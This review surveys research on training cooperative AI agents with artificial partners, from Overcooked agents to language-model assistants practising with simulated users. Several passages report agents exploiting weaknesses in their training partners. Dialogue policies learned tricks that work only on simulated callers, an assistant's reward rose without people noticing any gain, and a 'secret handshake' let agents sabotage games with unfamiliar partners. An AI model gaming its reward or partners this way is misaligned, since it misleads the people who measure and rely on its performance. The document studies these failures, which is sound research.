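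Participants' comments about the clone-trained agent were less favourable than its score in the harder kitchen. One complained that it "was not helping much, it was doing its own thing". Participants also improved during the study, and about half said they were new to Overcooked. As in 2019, part of each score reflects people learning to cope with the agent.

### Since 2025

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, kept the generative model but changed how the program chooses partners. Instead of drawing codes at random, a second learner searches for codes that produce difficult partners. Simply looking for the lowest team score would favour useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. The search therefore maximises

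V(ρ, ρ) − V(ρ, π)

where V is the expected team score, ρ is the generated partner and π is the agent in training. The difference is large when the partner works well with a copy of itself but badly with the agent. A partner that never cooks scores nothing with anyone, so choosing it gains nothing. The search cannot alter the generative model itself, which prevents it from inventing partners that deliberately sabotage the game.

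In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter and about the same as GAMMA in Counter Circuit. The comparison included a clone-trained agent, which was not the strongest rival. Both the new method and this study's version of GAMMA learned only from artificial games, so the result does not show whether human recordings would have improved them.

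Since then, clones have remained common as test partners. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery* tested agents with one in the five original kitchens in May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues did the same in November. In their study with 73 people, the best agent had trained without any human data. None of the other agents had trained with a clone, so the study does not show how much a good model of human play would add to the newest methods.

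## Overcooked: replacing people with varied partners and kitchens

An agent that trains with a single clone of human play, as Carroll and colleagues' best agent did, can treat the clone's habits as fixed features of the kitchen. If it trains with many partners whose habits conflict, it must identify which kind of partner it is playing with to do well with all of them. Since 2021, several teams have used such varied partners to train agents without any human data.

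A short extension of the formula for a single fixed partner shows what changes. Suppose that the program draws partner i from a set with probability w_i and keeps it for the whole game. Nothing tells the learner which partner it has, but it can see what the partner does. By Bayes' rule, once the partner has taken actions b_1 to b_{t−1} in states s_1 to s_{t−1}, the probability that it is partner i is proportional to

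w_i(t) ∝ w_i · p_i(b_1 | s_1) · … · p_i(b_{t−1} | s_{t−1})

At the start of a game, the learner faces the average of all the partners. As evidence accumulates, the weights in that average shift towards the partner it actually has, so a learner with a memory can adapt its play to that partner. The careful policy in the ten-round game did this with a set of two partners. Each partner's own rule, p_i, stays the same throughout.

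### Fictitious co-play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method, fictitious co-play. In the first stage, 32 agents learn Overcooked by self-play from different random starting points. Because they never play together, they can settle on different habits, such as which way to walk around a ring-shaped kitchen. The program saves three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a version that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. In the second stage, a new agent trains with one of these 96 frozen versions, chosen at random for each game.

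Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the saved versions from each run differ in skill. This variation in skill made a large difference. In tests with a clone of human play, the new agent and the clone delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the finished versions. When it had trained with three versions from each of four runs, they delivered 8.4, so twelve partners of mixed skill trained a better agent than 32 experts did. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 barely improved the score.

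Training with unskilled partners probably helps because expert partners keep moving and always do their share. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely move, a behaviour that self-play agents never encounter in training. An untrained network is an extreme case of this behaviour, so the learner has to find a way around it and, where the kitchen allows, do the whole job alone.

The team then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. The fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups with them than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a clone (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly to the clone-trained agent (p = .047). However, the clone-trained agent learned with a poorer clone than the 2019 agent did, one trained on half of five recorded games per kitchen rather than half of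 12 to 17. The result therefore shows that varied artificial partners beat a small amount of human data, but it is weaker evidence about a large amount.

Every partner in the set is trying, with more or less skill, to earn the same reward, so the set leaves out people who want something else. In one kitchen that Yu and colleagues describe, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so self-play agents all cook onions. A person who dislikes onions may pick up only tomatoes, and a fictitious co-play agent then spoils the person's soup. Yu and colleagues conclude that the set should also include partners with preferences that the score does not reward.

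Independent runs may also produce partners that differ only in small ways. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method, CoMeDi, that rewards new partners for scoring badly with the existing ones. The paper also reports that people follow several conventions, and that the convention that plain self-play produced worked well only half the time in situations where conventions mattered. But Chaudhary and colleagues explain that rewarding incompatibility can backfire, because an agent may learn a secret handshake, cooperate with any partner that completes it, and sabotage the game with everyone else. CoMeDi counters this by starting some practice games from situations that arose with other partners, so that an agent cannot easily tell whom it is playing with.

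### Cross-play: testing agents with strangers

Before they pay people to play, researchers usually test agents in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose that a method has produced n agents, π_1 to π_n, from different random starting points. Every agent plays with every other, and the cross-play score is

(1 / n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} S(π_i, π_j)

where S is the expected team score. The self-play score is the average of S(π_i, π_i), with each agent paired with its own copy. If the first number is far below the second, the agents depend on habits that strangers don't share.

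In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both scores for ten agents per method. They used Overcooked and a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals.

| Game | Plain self-play: with a copy | Plain self-play: with strangers | Fictitious co-play: with a copy | Fictitious co-play: with strangers |
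|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals | 990 | 77 | 987 | 236 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 103 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 159 | 166 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 128 | 140 |

In Overcooked, fictitious co-play removed the gap, but its agents scored lower with copies of themselves than self-play agents did with theirs. In the game with four goals, most of the gap remained. Four agents can divide four goals, one each, in 4! = 24 ways, and the partner set evidently did not cover enough of them.

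A good cross-play score is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success with people. Agents trained by the same method may share an odd habit that helps them work together but would confuse a person.

### One agent, many kitchens

Training can also vary the environment instead of the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent by self-play, with a different kitchen in each game. Although the agent only ever partnered with itself, it learned to play better with unfamiliar partners.

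They first tried the idea in a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides, earn 3 points for each step they stand on different green squares, and lose 1 point every step. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents. One self-play pair may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" and another on the opposite, so agents from different pairs collide. Fictitious co-play agents learned to respond to either choice, but failed when the squares moved.

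Jha and colleagues trained their agent with the squares and starting positions placed at random, but never in the arrangement used for the test. With unfamiliar partners in that arrangement, it earned 0.931 of the maximum. A perfect partner would need three steps to reach its square and then gain 2 points a step for the other 97, for a total of 191 points out of 200, or 0.955.

The likely reason is that a fixed rule like "red goes up" is useless when the squares could be anywhere. The agent needs a rule based on the situation, such as going to whichever square the other agent is not approaching, which also works with a partner it has not trained with.

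For Overcooked, the team wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the pots, ingredients and counters at random, and rotates the result. The program can produce about 10^17 playable kitchens. Agents trained in these kitchens scored higher with human partners than agents trained with partner populations, and participants rated them the best cooperators of all the agents.

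Varying the kitchen does not remove every arbitrary habit. Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of training in a game where two agents must meet on one of two goals. The agents coped well with new goal positions but scored lower with unfamiliar partners. This makes sense, because a convention such as "always choose the goal on the left" works wherever the goals are. Kang and colleagues found something similar in Overcooked, where their agents trained across kitchens scored 52 with unfamiliar partners in Counter Circuit and 81 in Forced Coordination, below the fictitious co-play agents in both. The comparison is probably unfair, because the fictitious co-play agents had practised in the test kitchens.

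### Varying partners and kitchens together

The obvious next step is to combine the two kinds of variety. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's team tried this with standard networks and got poor results. Zhang and colleagues' own version, called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), did better. With m for the kitchen and ρ for the partner, the three methods differ in what they average over:

| Method | What the agent π maximises |
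|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Average of S(π, ρ; m) over partners ρ, in one kitchen |
| Training across kitchens | Average of S(π, π; m) over kitchens m |
| CECP | Average of S(π, ρ; m) over partners ρ and kitchens m |

In the first stage of CECP, several agents learn separately by self-play, each across a stream of random kitchens. The program takes six of them, saves an early, a middle and a late version of each, and freezes all 18 versions. In the second stage, a new agent trains with a random partner in a random kitchen.

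The addition that made this workable is next-state prediction, an idea that Zhang and colleagues took from Ndousse and colleagues' work on learning from experts. The agent's network summarises the game so far in a list of numbers, z_t. From z_t and the agent's own action a_t, it must predict the next state of the kitchen, and training penalises the loss

L = −log p(s_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)

The next state includes the partner's position and what the partner is holding, so z_t has to contain information about the partner to predict it. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction.

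The 73 participants each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP earned the highest average score although, unlike four of its five rivals, it had never trained in either kitchen. After each game, participants rated the agent on a five-point scale. They gave CECP the highest rating for "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" and the lowest for being frustrating or getting in the way. The rivals did not include GAMMA, Chaudhary and colleagues' agent or Kang and colleagues' agent, so the study does not show which method works best with people.

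The agent's behaviour partly supports the rating for adaptability. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, the nearer pot contains one onion and the farther pot contains two. A soup needs three onions. With a fully trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot and leave the rest to the partner. With a less trained partner, it more often walks to the farther pot, which guarantees that at least one soup starts cooking.

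Zhang and colleagues could also predict the partner's stage of training from z_t with a simple classifier, which became more accurate as the game went on. They found no such information in the agent trained across kitchens by self-play alone. In games with people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched the Overcooked experience participants reported. They add that z_t captures a partner's skill broadly but contains little about what that particular partner intends.

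More varied partners do not seem to explain CECP's success. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each partner set act in the same situation, using

H(average policy) − average of H(each policy)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an action is. The result is zero if all the partners behave identically. Averaged over the five kitchens, it was 0.30 for CECP's partners, 0.31 for fictitious co-play's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's. CoMeDi had the most varied partners, yet its agent scored lower with people than CECP. How an agent uses variety seems to matter at least as much as how much of it there is.

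### Choosing partners for their difficulty

When partners are drawn at random, the learner spends many games with ones it already plays well with. Chaudhary and colleagues' adversarial method instead searches a frozen generative model for partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with the learner. At first the search tried partners of all kinds. It then settled on one kind and later moved to another, presumably because the learner had learned to play with the first. A version that looked for the lowest team score stayed mostly with one group of useless partners and produced a weaker agent.

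The team's 40 participants rated the resulting agent about as frustrating as its rivals, despite its higher score in the harder kitchen. The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is. Each person played six games, for a total of 240, yet the reported p-values go as low as 10^−181. So few games could hardly produce a value that low if each counted as one observation.

Kang and colleagues create variety by making certain situations unattractive. During training, a partner loses points whenever the game comes close to a "blocked" state s̃:

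R̃ = R − α / (distance between s′ and s̃ + ε)

Here R is the normal reward, s′ is the new state, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the blocked state lies on the partner's usual route, the partner has to find another way to do the job. It is still rewarded for delivering soup, so it becomes awkward to work with but still cooperates. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would leave the partner unable to do the job, so the program gradually stops choosing states that the partner can't do well without. The learner plays half its games with these partners and half with copies of itself.

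In the game with four goals, this raised the cross-play score to 957. In Counter Circuit the score reached 168, but fell to 38 when the team left out the partners with blocked states. Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play one-minute games in all five kitchens. Their agent scored highest in every kitchen, collided with people least often per delivery, and received the best ratings for smooth coordination. The team tuned its own method for each environment but ran the rival methods with their published settings, which may account for some of the lead.

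### When agents model their partners

CECP's prediction loss pushes the agent to keep track of its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent would learn to do this when trained on reward alone. They used small Overcooked kitchens and recurrent agents, whose networks carry a memory from one step to the next.

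The frozen partners varied in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The learner could not see these speeds directly, but it had an extra action that told the partner which job to do, so it could use its partner's strengths if it worked them out. After training, it played with partners whose combinations of speeds it had not met. It earned more reward than either an agent without memory or one trained with a single partner, and it tended to give each partner the job that the partner did faster.

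The team then trained simple classifiers to read a partner's speeds from the agent's memory.

| Training condition | Information about partners in memory |
|---|---|
| Varied partners, and the agent assigns the jobs | Most |
| One partner, and the agent assigns the jobs | Less |
| Varied partners, but the agent cannot assign the jobs | Least |

Variety alone was therefore not enough. An agent that met many partners but had no way to respond to their strengths retained less about its partners than an agent that had met only one. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made their agent faster, it settled on a way of playing that ignored its partner's abilities. Agents in the SocialAI School likewise ignored a peer's demonstrations when they could get the apple without them.

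In another experiment, the program replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent switched the new partner to the other job. The agent had experienced such a change in half its training games, at an unpredictable moment. The team also trained "blind" agents, which knew only their own position, the direction they faced and what they held. With partners that ranged from skilled to completely random, these agents averaged 9.43 soups a game, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner. The blind agents could probably tell a good partner by whether ingredients kept arriving.

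No people took part in these experiments, and a person's job cannot be set with a switch. A human partner might refuse an assignment or get faster at a job through practice, whereas these partners' speeds never changed during a game unless the program replaced them. CECP's agents could not set a partner's job and still kept track of skill, so control over the partner is one way to achieve partner modelling, and prediction may be another.

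### What the original game did not test

Most of this evidence comes from the original Overcooked, which requires little of a partner because both players see the whole kitchen and neither knows anything the other needs to find out. Gessler and colleagues showed that self-play agents play much better with strangers when their practice games start from a wider range of situations. Their new version, OvercookedV2, adds problems that practice in more situations should not solve.

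Each player now sees only the area nearby, and there are several recipes. A sign shows which soup to cook, and in the new kitchens one player can see it while the other needs to know. The kitchens come in three types:

- In "grounded coordination" kitchens, the informed player can press a button that reveals the recipe to both, at a small cost in points.
- In "test-time protocol formation" kitchens, there is no button. The players learn only whether a delivery was correct, and have to work out a code as they go.
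- In "demo cook" kitchens, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed player has to show the recipe by starting to cook it.

Agents trained together quickly develop signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Partners they haven't trained with misread these signals and deliver the wrong soup, which loses points, so average scores can be negative.

| Kitchen | Self-play, with a copy | Self-play, with strangers | Self-play from varied situations, with strangers | Fictitious co-play, with strangers |
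|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Protocol formation, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 1 |

Practising from varied situations had worked well in the original game, but here it helped much only in the simple demo kitchen. Fictitious co-play did better than the other methods in the first two kitchens but still scored low. In the demo kitchen, agents trained this way scored only 22 even when paired with copies of themselves, so they had barely learned to cook. Gessler and colleagues used a small set of partners and suggest that a larger one might help.

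In the protocol kitchens, though, more partners of the same kind might not be enough. For a signal to acquire a meaning during the game, at least one player has to revise their interpretation of it after a wrong delivery. A frozen partner with a fixed code lets the learner practise decoding that code. Two people would more likely settle on a code together, with both revising their interpretations as they play. Zhang and colleagues name OvercookedV2 as a future test for CECP.

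### Partners with human limits

Partners from self-play can differ from each other and still all be unlike people if they react instantly and see perfectly. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built partners with human physical limits without recording human play to train them. They used a spacecraft-landing game in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

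The partners' limits are based on research on human perception and movement. A partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then has to wait before it can start a new action. It registers a new speed only when the difference exceeds 7 to 11 per cent, in line with Weber's law, under which people notice a change only if it is a large enough proportion of the original amount. Each of the 45 partners has its own delays and sensitivity.

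To check the resemblance, the team had 20 colleagues play alone and compared them with the agents on 22 measures, such as how long they held each key. The overall difference between two groups X and Y was the energy distance

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

The first term is the average difference between a player from one group and a player from the other. The other two terms subtract the average differences within each group. The distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for agents without limits, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The constrained agents fired the side thrusters 1.62 times a second, which was closer to the human rate of 0.94 than the 6.12 for agents without limits. But they corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286, and they varied less than people in how long they held the main engine.

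Agents trained with these partners did about as well with unfamiliar partners as agents trained with population methods. Averaged over four types of artificial partner, they earned 250.8, compared with 244.4 for fictitious co-play and 251.7 for another population method. Their scores also did not fall with types of partner they had not trained with, while the population-trained agents' scores did. Simmons and colleagues caution that this is partly because the constrained partners are the hardest for everyone, so any change of partner makes the game easier. All the partners in these tests were artificial, and a study with 100 people is still to come.

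The constrained partners also had no experience of teamwork. They had learned to land the craft alone, and during joint play they could not see what their teammate's engine was doing. Simmons and colleagues accept that their method covers only the first moments of working with someone: "Humans are not static policies themselves, and adapt to their partners over time." They intend their agents as a starting point for further training with people.

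The same limit applies to the other partners, however varied they are. A frozen network with a memory could in principle adjust to the learner during a game, but the partners in fictitious co-play and CECP had trained only with copies of themselves, so their training did not reward learning to adjust. The state-blocking partners keep training while the learner does, but also only with their own copies. Chaudhary and colleagues' search responds to the learner's weaknesses only by choosing the next partner. In the formula for a varied set, the weights w_i change during a game as the learner finds out about its partner, but no p_i changes as a result of the partner finding out about the learner.

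Strouse and colleagues froze the agent's training partners so that it would have to adapt to them and could not rely on them to adapt to it. People, however, do try to adapt. One participant in their study said of some of the agents, "I could not find a way to adapt to them." Because frozen partners never try to adapt, training does not reward an agent for being easy to adapt to.

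## Language-model assistants trained with simulated users

Like game-playing agents, programs that talk with people need practice partners. The usual partner is a user simulator, a program that plays the human side of a conversation. Developers built such simulators long before language models, often with hand-written rules, and some of the problems they met have recurred in simulators that use language models.

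### Callers with an agenda

A spoken dialogue system helps telephone callers with tasks such as finding a restaurant. At each turn it can ask a question, confirm what it has heard or make a recommendation. Speech recognition makes mistakes, so researchers at the University of Cambridge built systems that track how likely each possible request is. Training one of these systems with conventional reinforcement learning required about 100,000 calls.

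In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, described a rule-based caller that could supply them. The caller's state S has two parts, an agenda A and a goal G, and the goal consists of constraints C and requests R:

S = (A, G), where G = (C, R)

For example, the constraints might be a central bar that serves beer, and the requests might be its name, address and phone number. The agenda is a stack of things the caller still has to say. It starts with the constraints on top, then the requests, and a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn, the caller says a random but usually small number of items from the top of the stack, which are then removed. After each reply from the system, rules add new items to the top and remove any that are no longer needed. If the system offers a wine bar and asks about the price range, the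 rules put "cheap" on the stack and a correction on top of it, so the caller insists on beer first and mentions the price a turn later.

This caller's behaviour depends on what the system does and on what has already happened in the call. But the rules stay the same from call to call, and the designers set the probabilities by hand. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues, in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, later estimated the probabilities from data on real users.

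A system trained with the hand-set version worked well with people. Forty volunteers made 160 calls, and the system recommended a suitable place in 145 of them, although it misrecognised about 30 per cent of words. The result shows that a rule-based caller can train a usable system. Schatzmann and colleagues tested only one trained policy, so they could not tell whether training with real callers would have produced a better one.

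### Asking for everything at once

A 2005 Cambridge study by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, had already shown how such training can go wrong. The team built three simulated callers from 697 recorded calls to travel-booking systems. The simplest used only the system's last action and chose each reply according to how often people had given it in the recordings. The most sophisticated also had a goal and a simple memory. The team then trained a flight-booking policy with each caller, adding 20 points for a completed booking and deducting 1 point for every action the system took.

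All three policies learned to open the call by asking for the departure city, destination, date and time at once. On average, they requested more than 90 per cent of the missing details at each turn, compared with 24 to 43 per cent for the hand-written systems in the recordings. Real callers would struggle to answer so many questions together, but none of the simulated callers did. This is script exploitation, as with the StarCraft units that could lure an enemy back and forth, but here the policies exploited statistical models of human behaviour.

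In tests that used only simulated callers, the policy trained with the simplest caller scored 129.9 with that caller, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system. Its score fell to 62.9 with the most sophisticated caller. The policy had learned to repeat a detail back without asking a question, because the simplest caller always replied to this. The other callers often stayed silent, as people do when there is nothing to correct. Policies trained with the two better callers did about as well with the simplest caller as the policy trained with it.

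### Training over the telephone

In 2011, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained a spoken dialogue system on live calls instead of using a simulator (*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*). They recruited 252 people online, who made 2,960 calls in 24 days. At that rate, 100,000 calls would have taken more than two years, so the team needed a method that could learn from far fewer.

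Like Q-learning, their method estimated the long-run reward of each action in each situation, but it also tracked the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumed that similar situations have similar values, so one call also informed estimates for situations that had not yet come up. To choose an action, the system drew a random value for each action from a normal distribution with that action's estimated mean and variance, then took the action with the highest draw. It therefore kept trying actions whose values were uncertain but rarely repeated ones that had clearly failed, which spared callers some of the worst experiences.

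At the end of each call, people pressed 1 if they thought they had completed their assigned task and 0 if not. The system earned 20 points for a 1 and lost a point for every turn. After 680 calls, its success rate did not differ significantly from that of a policy fully trained with a simulator and tested by people in 466 separate calls. Gašić and colleagues suggest this may be because the simulator, which took several years' work, closely matched real callers. A comparison of this size could also have missed a modest difference.

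When training continued, performance rose and fell in long cycles instead of settling. The callers' ratings were unreliable. When the simulator-trained system had not fully completed the task, callers still rated 68 per cent of the calls as successes. For a system that acted at random, the figure was 26 per cent, probably because its failures were more obvious. In a separate test with simulated callers, reversing 30 per cent of the rewards did far more damage than errors in speech recognition. Training with real callers provided realistic behaviour but a poor reward signal, whereas a simulated caller's goal is known exactly.

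In their 2013 follow-up, *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues dealt with this problem by letting the system learn from a call only if the caller's rating agreed with an automatic check against the assigned task. The two agreed in 1,081 of the first 1,274 calls. People then tested three finished policies.

| Policy trained with | Calls in the test | Success rate |
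|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 calls from people | 410 | 96.8% |
| 10,000 simulated calls | 400 | 93.5% |
| 100,000 simulated calls | 397 | 91.2% |

The policy trained with people did significantly better than the other two. Gašić and colleagues point out that the lower score after 100,000 simulated calls suggests overfitting to the simulator, but the gap of 2.3 points between the two simulator-trained policies is small enough to be chance. Part of the advantage of live training may come from exposure to the speech recogniser's actual errors on telephone calls, which the simulator could only approximate. The automatic check worked because the researchers had assigned every task, so a system in ordinary use could not have relied on it.

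Each of these systems had between 11 and 16 kinds of action to choose from, and their results are now of historical interest. Current assistants write free text, and the simulated users they train with are usually language models too.

### Changing only the simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much the simulated user matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant, a small language model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and varied only the simulated user each copy practised with. All the main simulated users were versions of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

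| Simulated user | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Model told to act as a user | Same model |
| Role-play, real opening | Real user's message | Model told to act as a user |
| Role-play, personas | Real user's message | Model told to act as a particular type of user |
| Fine-tuned | Real user's message | Model trained further on real users' messages |

The role-play instructions already called for some realism by telling the model to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and stay focused on its goal. The personas added an impatient user, a careless typist, and a user who digresses and asks for things the assistant can't do.

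The fine-tuned simulator learned by behaviour cloning from about 269,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. It learned to predict each message the user wrote and when the user ended the conversation. Like Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked clones, the simulator sometimes got stuck and needed a hand-written rule to free it. When it repeated its previous message, the rule discarded the repeat and sampled a new message with slightly more randomness.

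Each practice conversation had a hidden aim z, a short description of what a real WildChat user had wanted. The simulated user was given z, but the assistant saw only the conversation so far:

o_t = (u_1, a_1, …, u_t)

where u is a user message and a is an assistant reply. After at most five exchanges, two other language models scored the conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant had met the user's aim, how useful it had been and how clearly it had written. The average of the two scores was the reward. These judges knew z, so they could mark down a polished answer to the wrong question.

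The training method, GRPO, ran five conversations from the same starting point and compared their rewards. Conversation i received the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five. Training then made the replies in above-average conversations more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. One full run took roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, more than 30 times the number of telephone calls in the 2011 study.

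### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants with 283 people. Each person chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants. A tie counted as half a win.

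| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play against the starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator against the starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing model therefore produced no improvement that people could detect, although the assistant's reward with that partner rose steeply. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but clear improvement. Participants often described the resulting assistant as more personal and more attentive to the conversation. When they preferred another assistant, it was often because they wanted a short or strictly formatted response.

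The study used only the simplest version of role-play, which also generated its own opening messages, so it can't separate the benefit of real openings from that of realistic later replies. The confidence intervals reflect only the variation between test conversations. Each assistant came from a single training run, and a second run with the same simulator might have produced a somewhat better or worse assistant.

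### Personas, size and the kind of task

To compare all the simulated users, the team used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held back from WildChat, with messages written by real users. The assistant writes the next reply, and three language models, different from the training judges, check it against a list of requirements. No people judge the replies. The assistant that meets more requirements wins.

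| Assistant trained with | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real opening | 59.9% |
| Role-play, personas | 61.3% |
| Role-play, personas, newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% |

Making the role-playing simulators more realistic helped, but most of the gain seems to have come from the real opening messages. The assistant trained with both personas and real openings won 51.0 per cent of the time against the one trained with real openings alone, well within the margin of error of an even split. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the persona-trained one 58.5 per cent of the time. Both had trained with real openings, so the realism of the later messages must have mattered too.

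Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the assistant. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently but doesn't behave any more like a user. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator did improve the assistant, but only at the largest of the three sizes. The team links this to perplexity, a measure of how well the simulator predicts unseen messages from real users, where lower is better. Perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.22 to 4.01 as the simulator grew. However, the larger fall came between the two smaller sizes, which trained almost equally good assistants, so perplexity seems at best a rough guide to how well a simulator trains an assistant.

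The choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of the requirements in most other categories, with the largest gains in creative writing (12.9 percentage points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). A mathematical problem usually has a right answer, which an assistant can reach or miss regardless of how well it deals with the user, whereas creative work depends heavily on what the user wants and how they react to a draft. The study with people used only writing tasks, where the choice of simulator matters most, so the 58 per cent probably overstates the improvement across everything people ask of assistants.

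### Swapping simulators

The team also paired each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with, much as cross-play pairs game agents from separate training runs. The scores below come from the judges used in training and are rescaled to 0–100. The last row shows scores with a second fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on later conversations with newer assistants and not used to train any of the assistants tested here.

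| Tested with | Starting model | Trained with role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with a role-playing user scores as well as any other when tested with that same user, but falls about ten points behind with either fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator does best with every simulated user, including the two role-playing users absent from its training. The 2005 study of simulated callers found the same pattern, in which training with one kind of simulator carried over to the other but not the reverse. In both studies, testing only with the training partner would have hidden the problem.

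With the fine-tuned user, the gap between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with role-play and real openings also grew with conversation length. Both assistants did worse in longer conversations, but the one trained with role-play declined faster. Each unfamiliar reply takes it further from the situations it practised in. With a role-playing user, the gap stayed about the same at any length.

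### Why a prompted model resembles a script

A language model told to play a user is not a script in the usual sense, since nobody writes its lines and it can respond to anything. What limits it as a training partner is how predictable its responses are. Suppose that every reply u consists of a move m, such as accepting a draft or objecting to its tone, and the wording w used to make it. Given the conversation so far, h, the unpredictability of the reply splits into two parts:

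H(u | h) = H(m | h) + H(w | m, h)

where H is entropy. A role-playing model can vary its wording a great deal while nearly always making the same move, such as politely supplying whatever the assistant has asked for. An assistant that practises with a hundred phrasings of "yes, that's fine" still learns only how to continue after a yes. Suh and colleagues describe such a user as a nearly deterministic environment. People, by contrast, rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

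These models are predictable because developers train them to be helpful, clear and cooperative assistants, and much of this behaviour remains when they play the user. Both the role-playing simulator and the fine-tuned one were frozen during the assistant's training, so neither could learn about the assistant from one conversation to the next. They differed in how closely their fixed behaviour resembled that of real users, so having a fixed partner did not in itself cause the failure with people.

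### Measuring the gap

In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured this resemblance directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The team had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, and compared their behaviour with that of 31 simulated customers given the same tasks and the same agent. The study did not train any agents.

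For each feature of behaviour, such as how often customers express uncertainty, the team compared the simulator's average M with the human average H:

2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

If people did something in 30 per cent of their messages and the simulator in 10 per cent, the score would be 2 × 10 / 40 × 100 = 50. The team grouped these scores into four areas: style, the way customers give information, requests for clarification, and reactions to mistakes. Two other scores measured whether the agent succeeded about as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulated customers rated the service as people did. The overall index is the average of the four area scores and these two.

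The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when the team compared separate groups of people with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar. They tended to provide all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course after an error where a person might have complained. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people. The simulated customers also rated the service too generously. For instance, GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were too high by 55 per cent of the scale.

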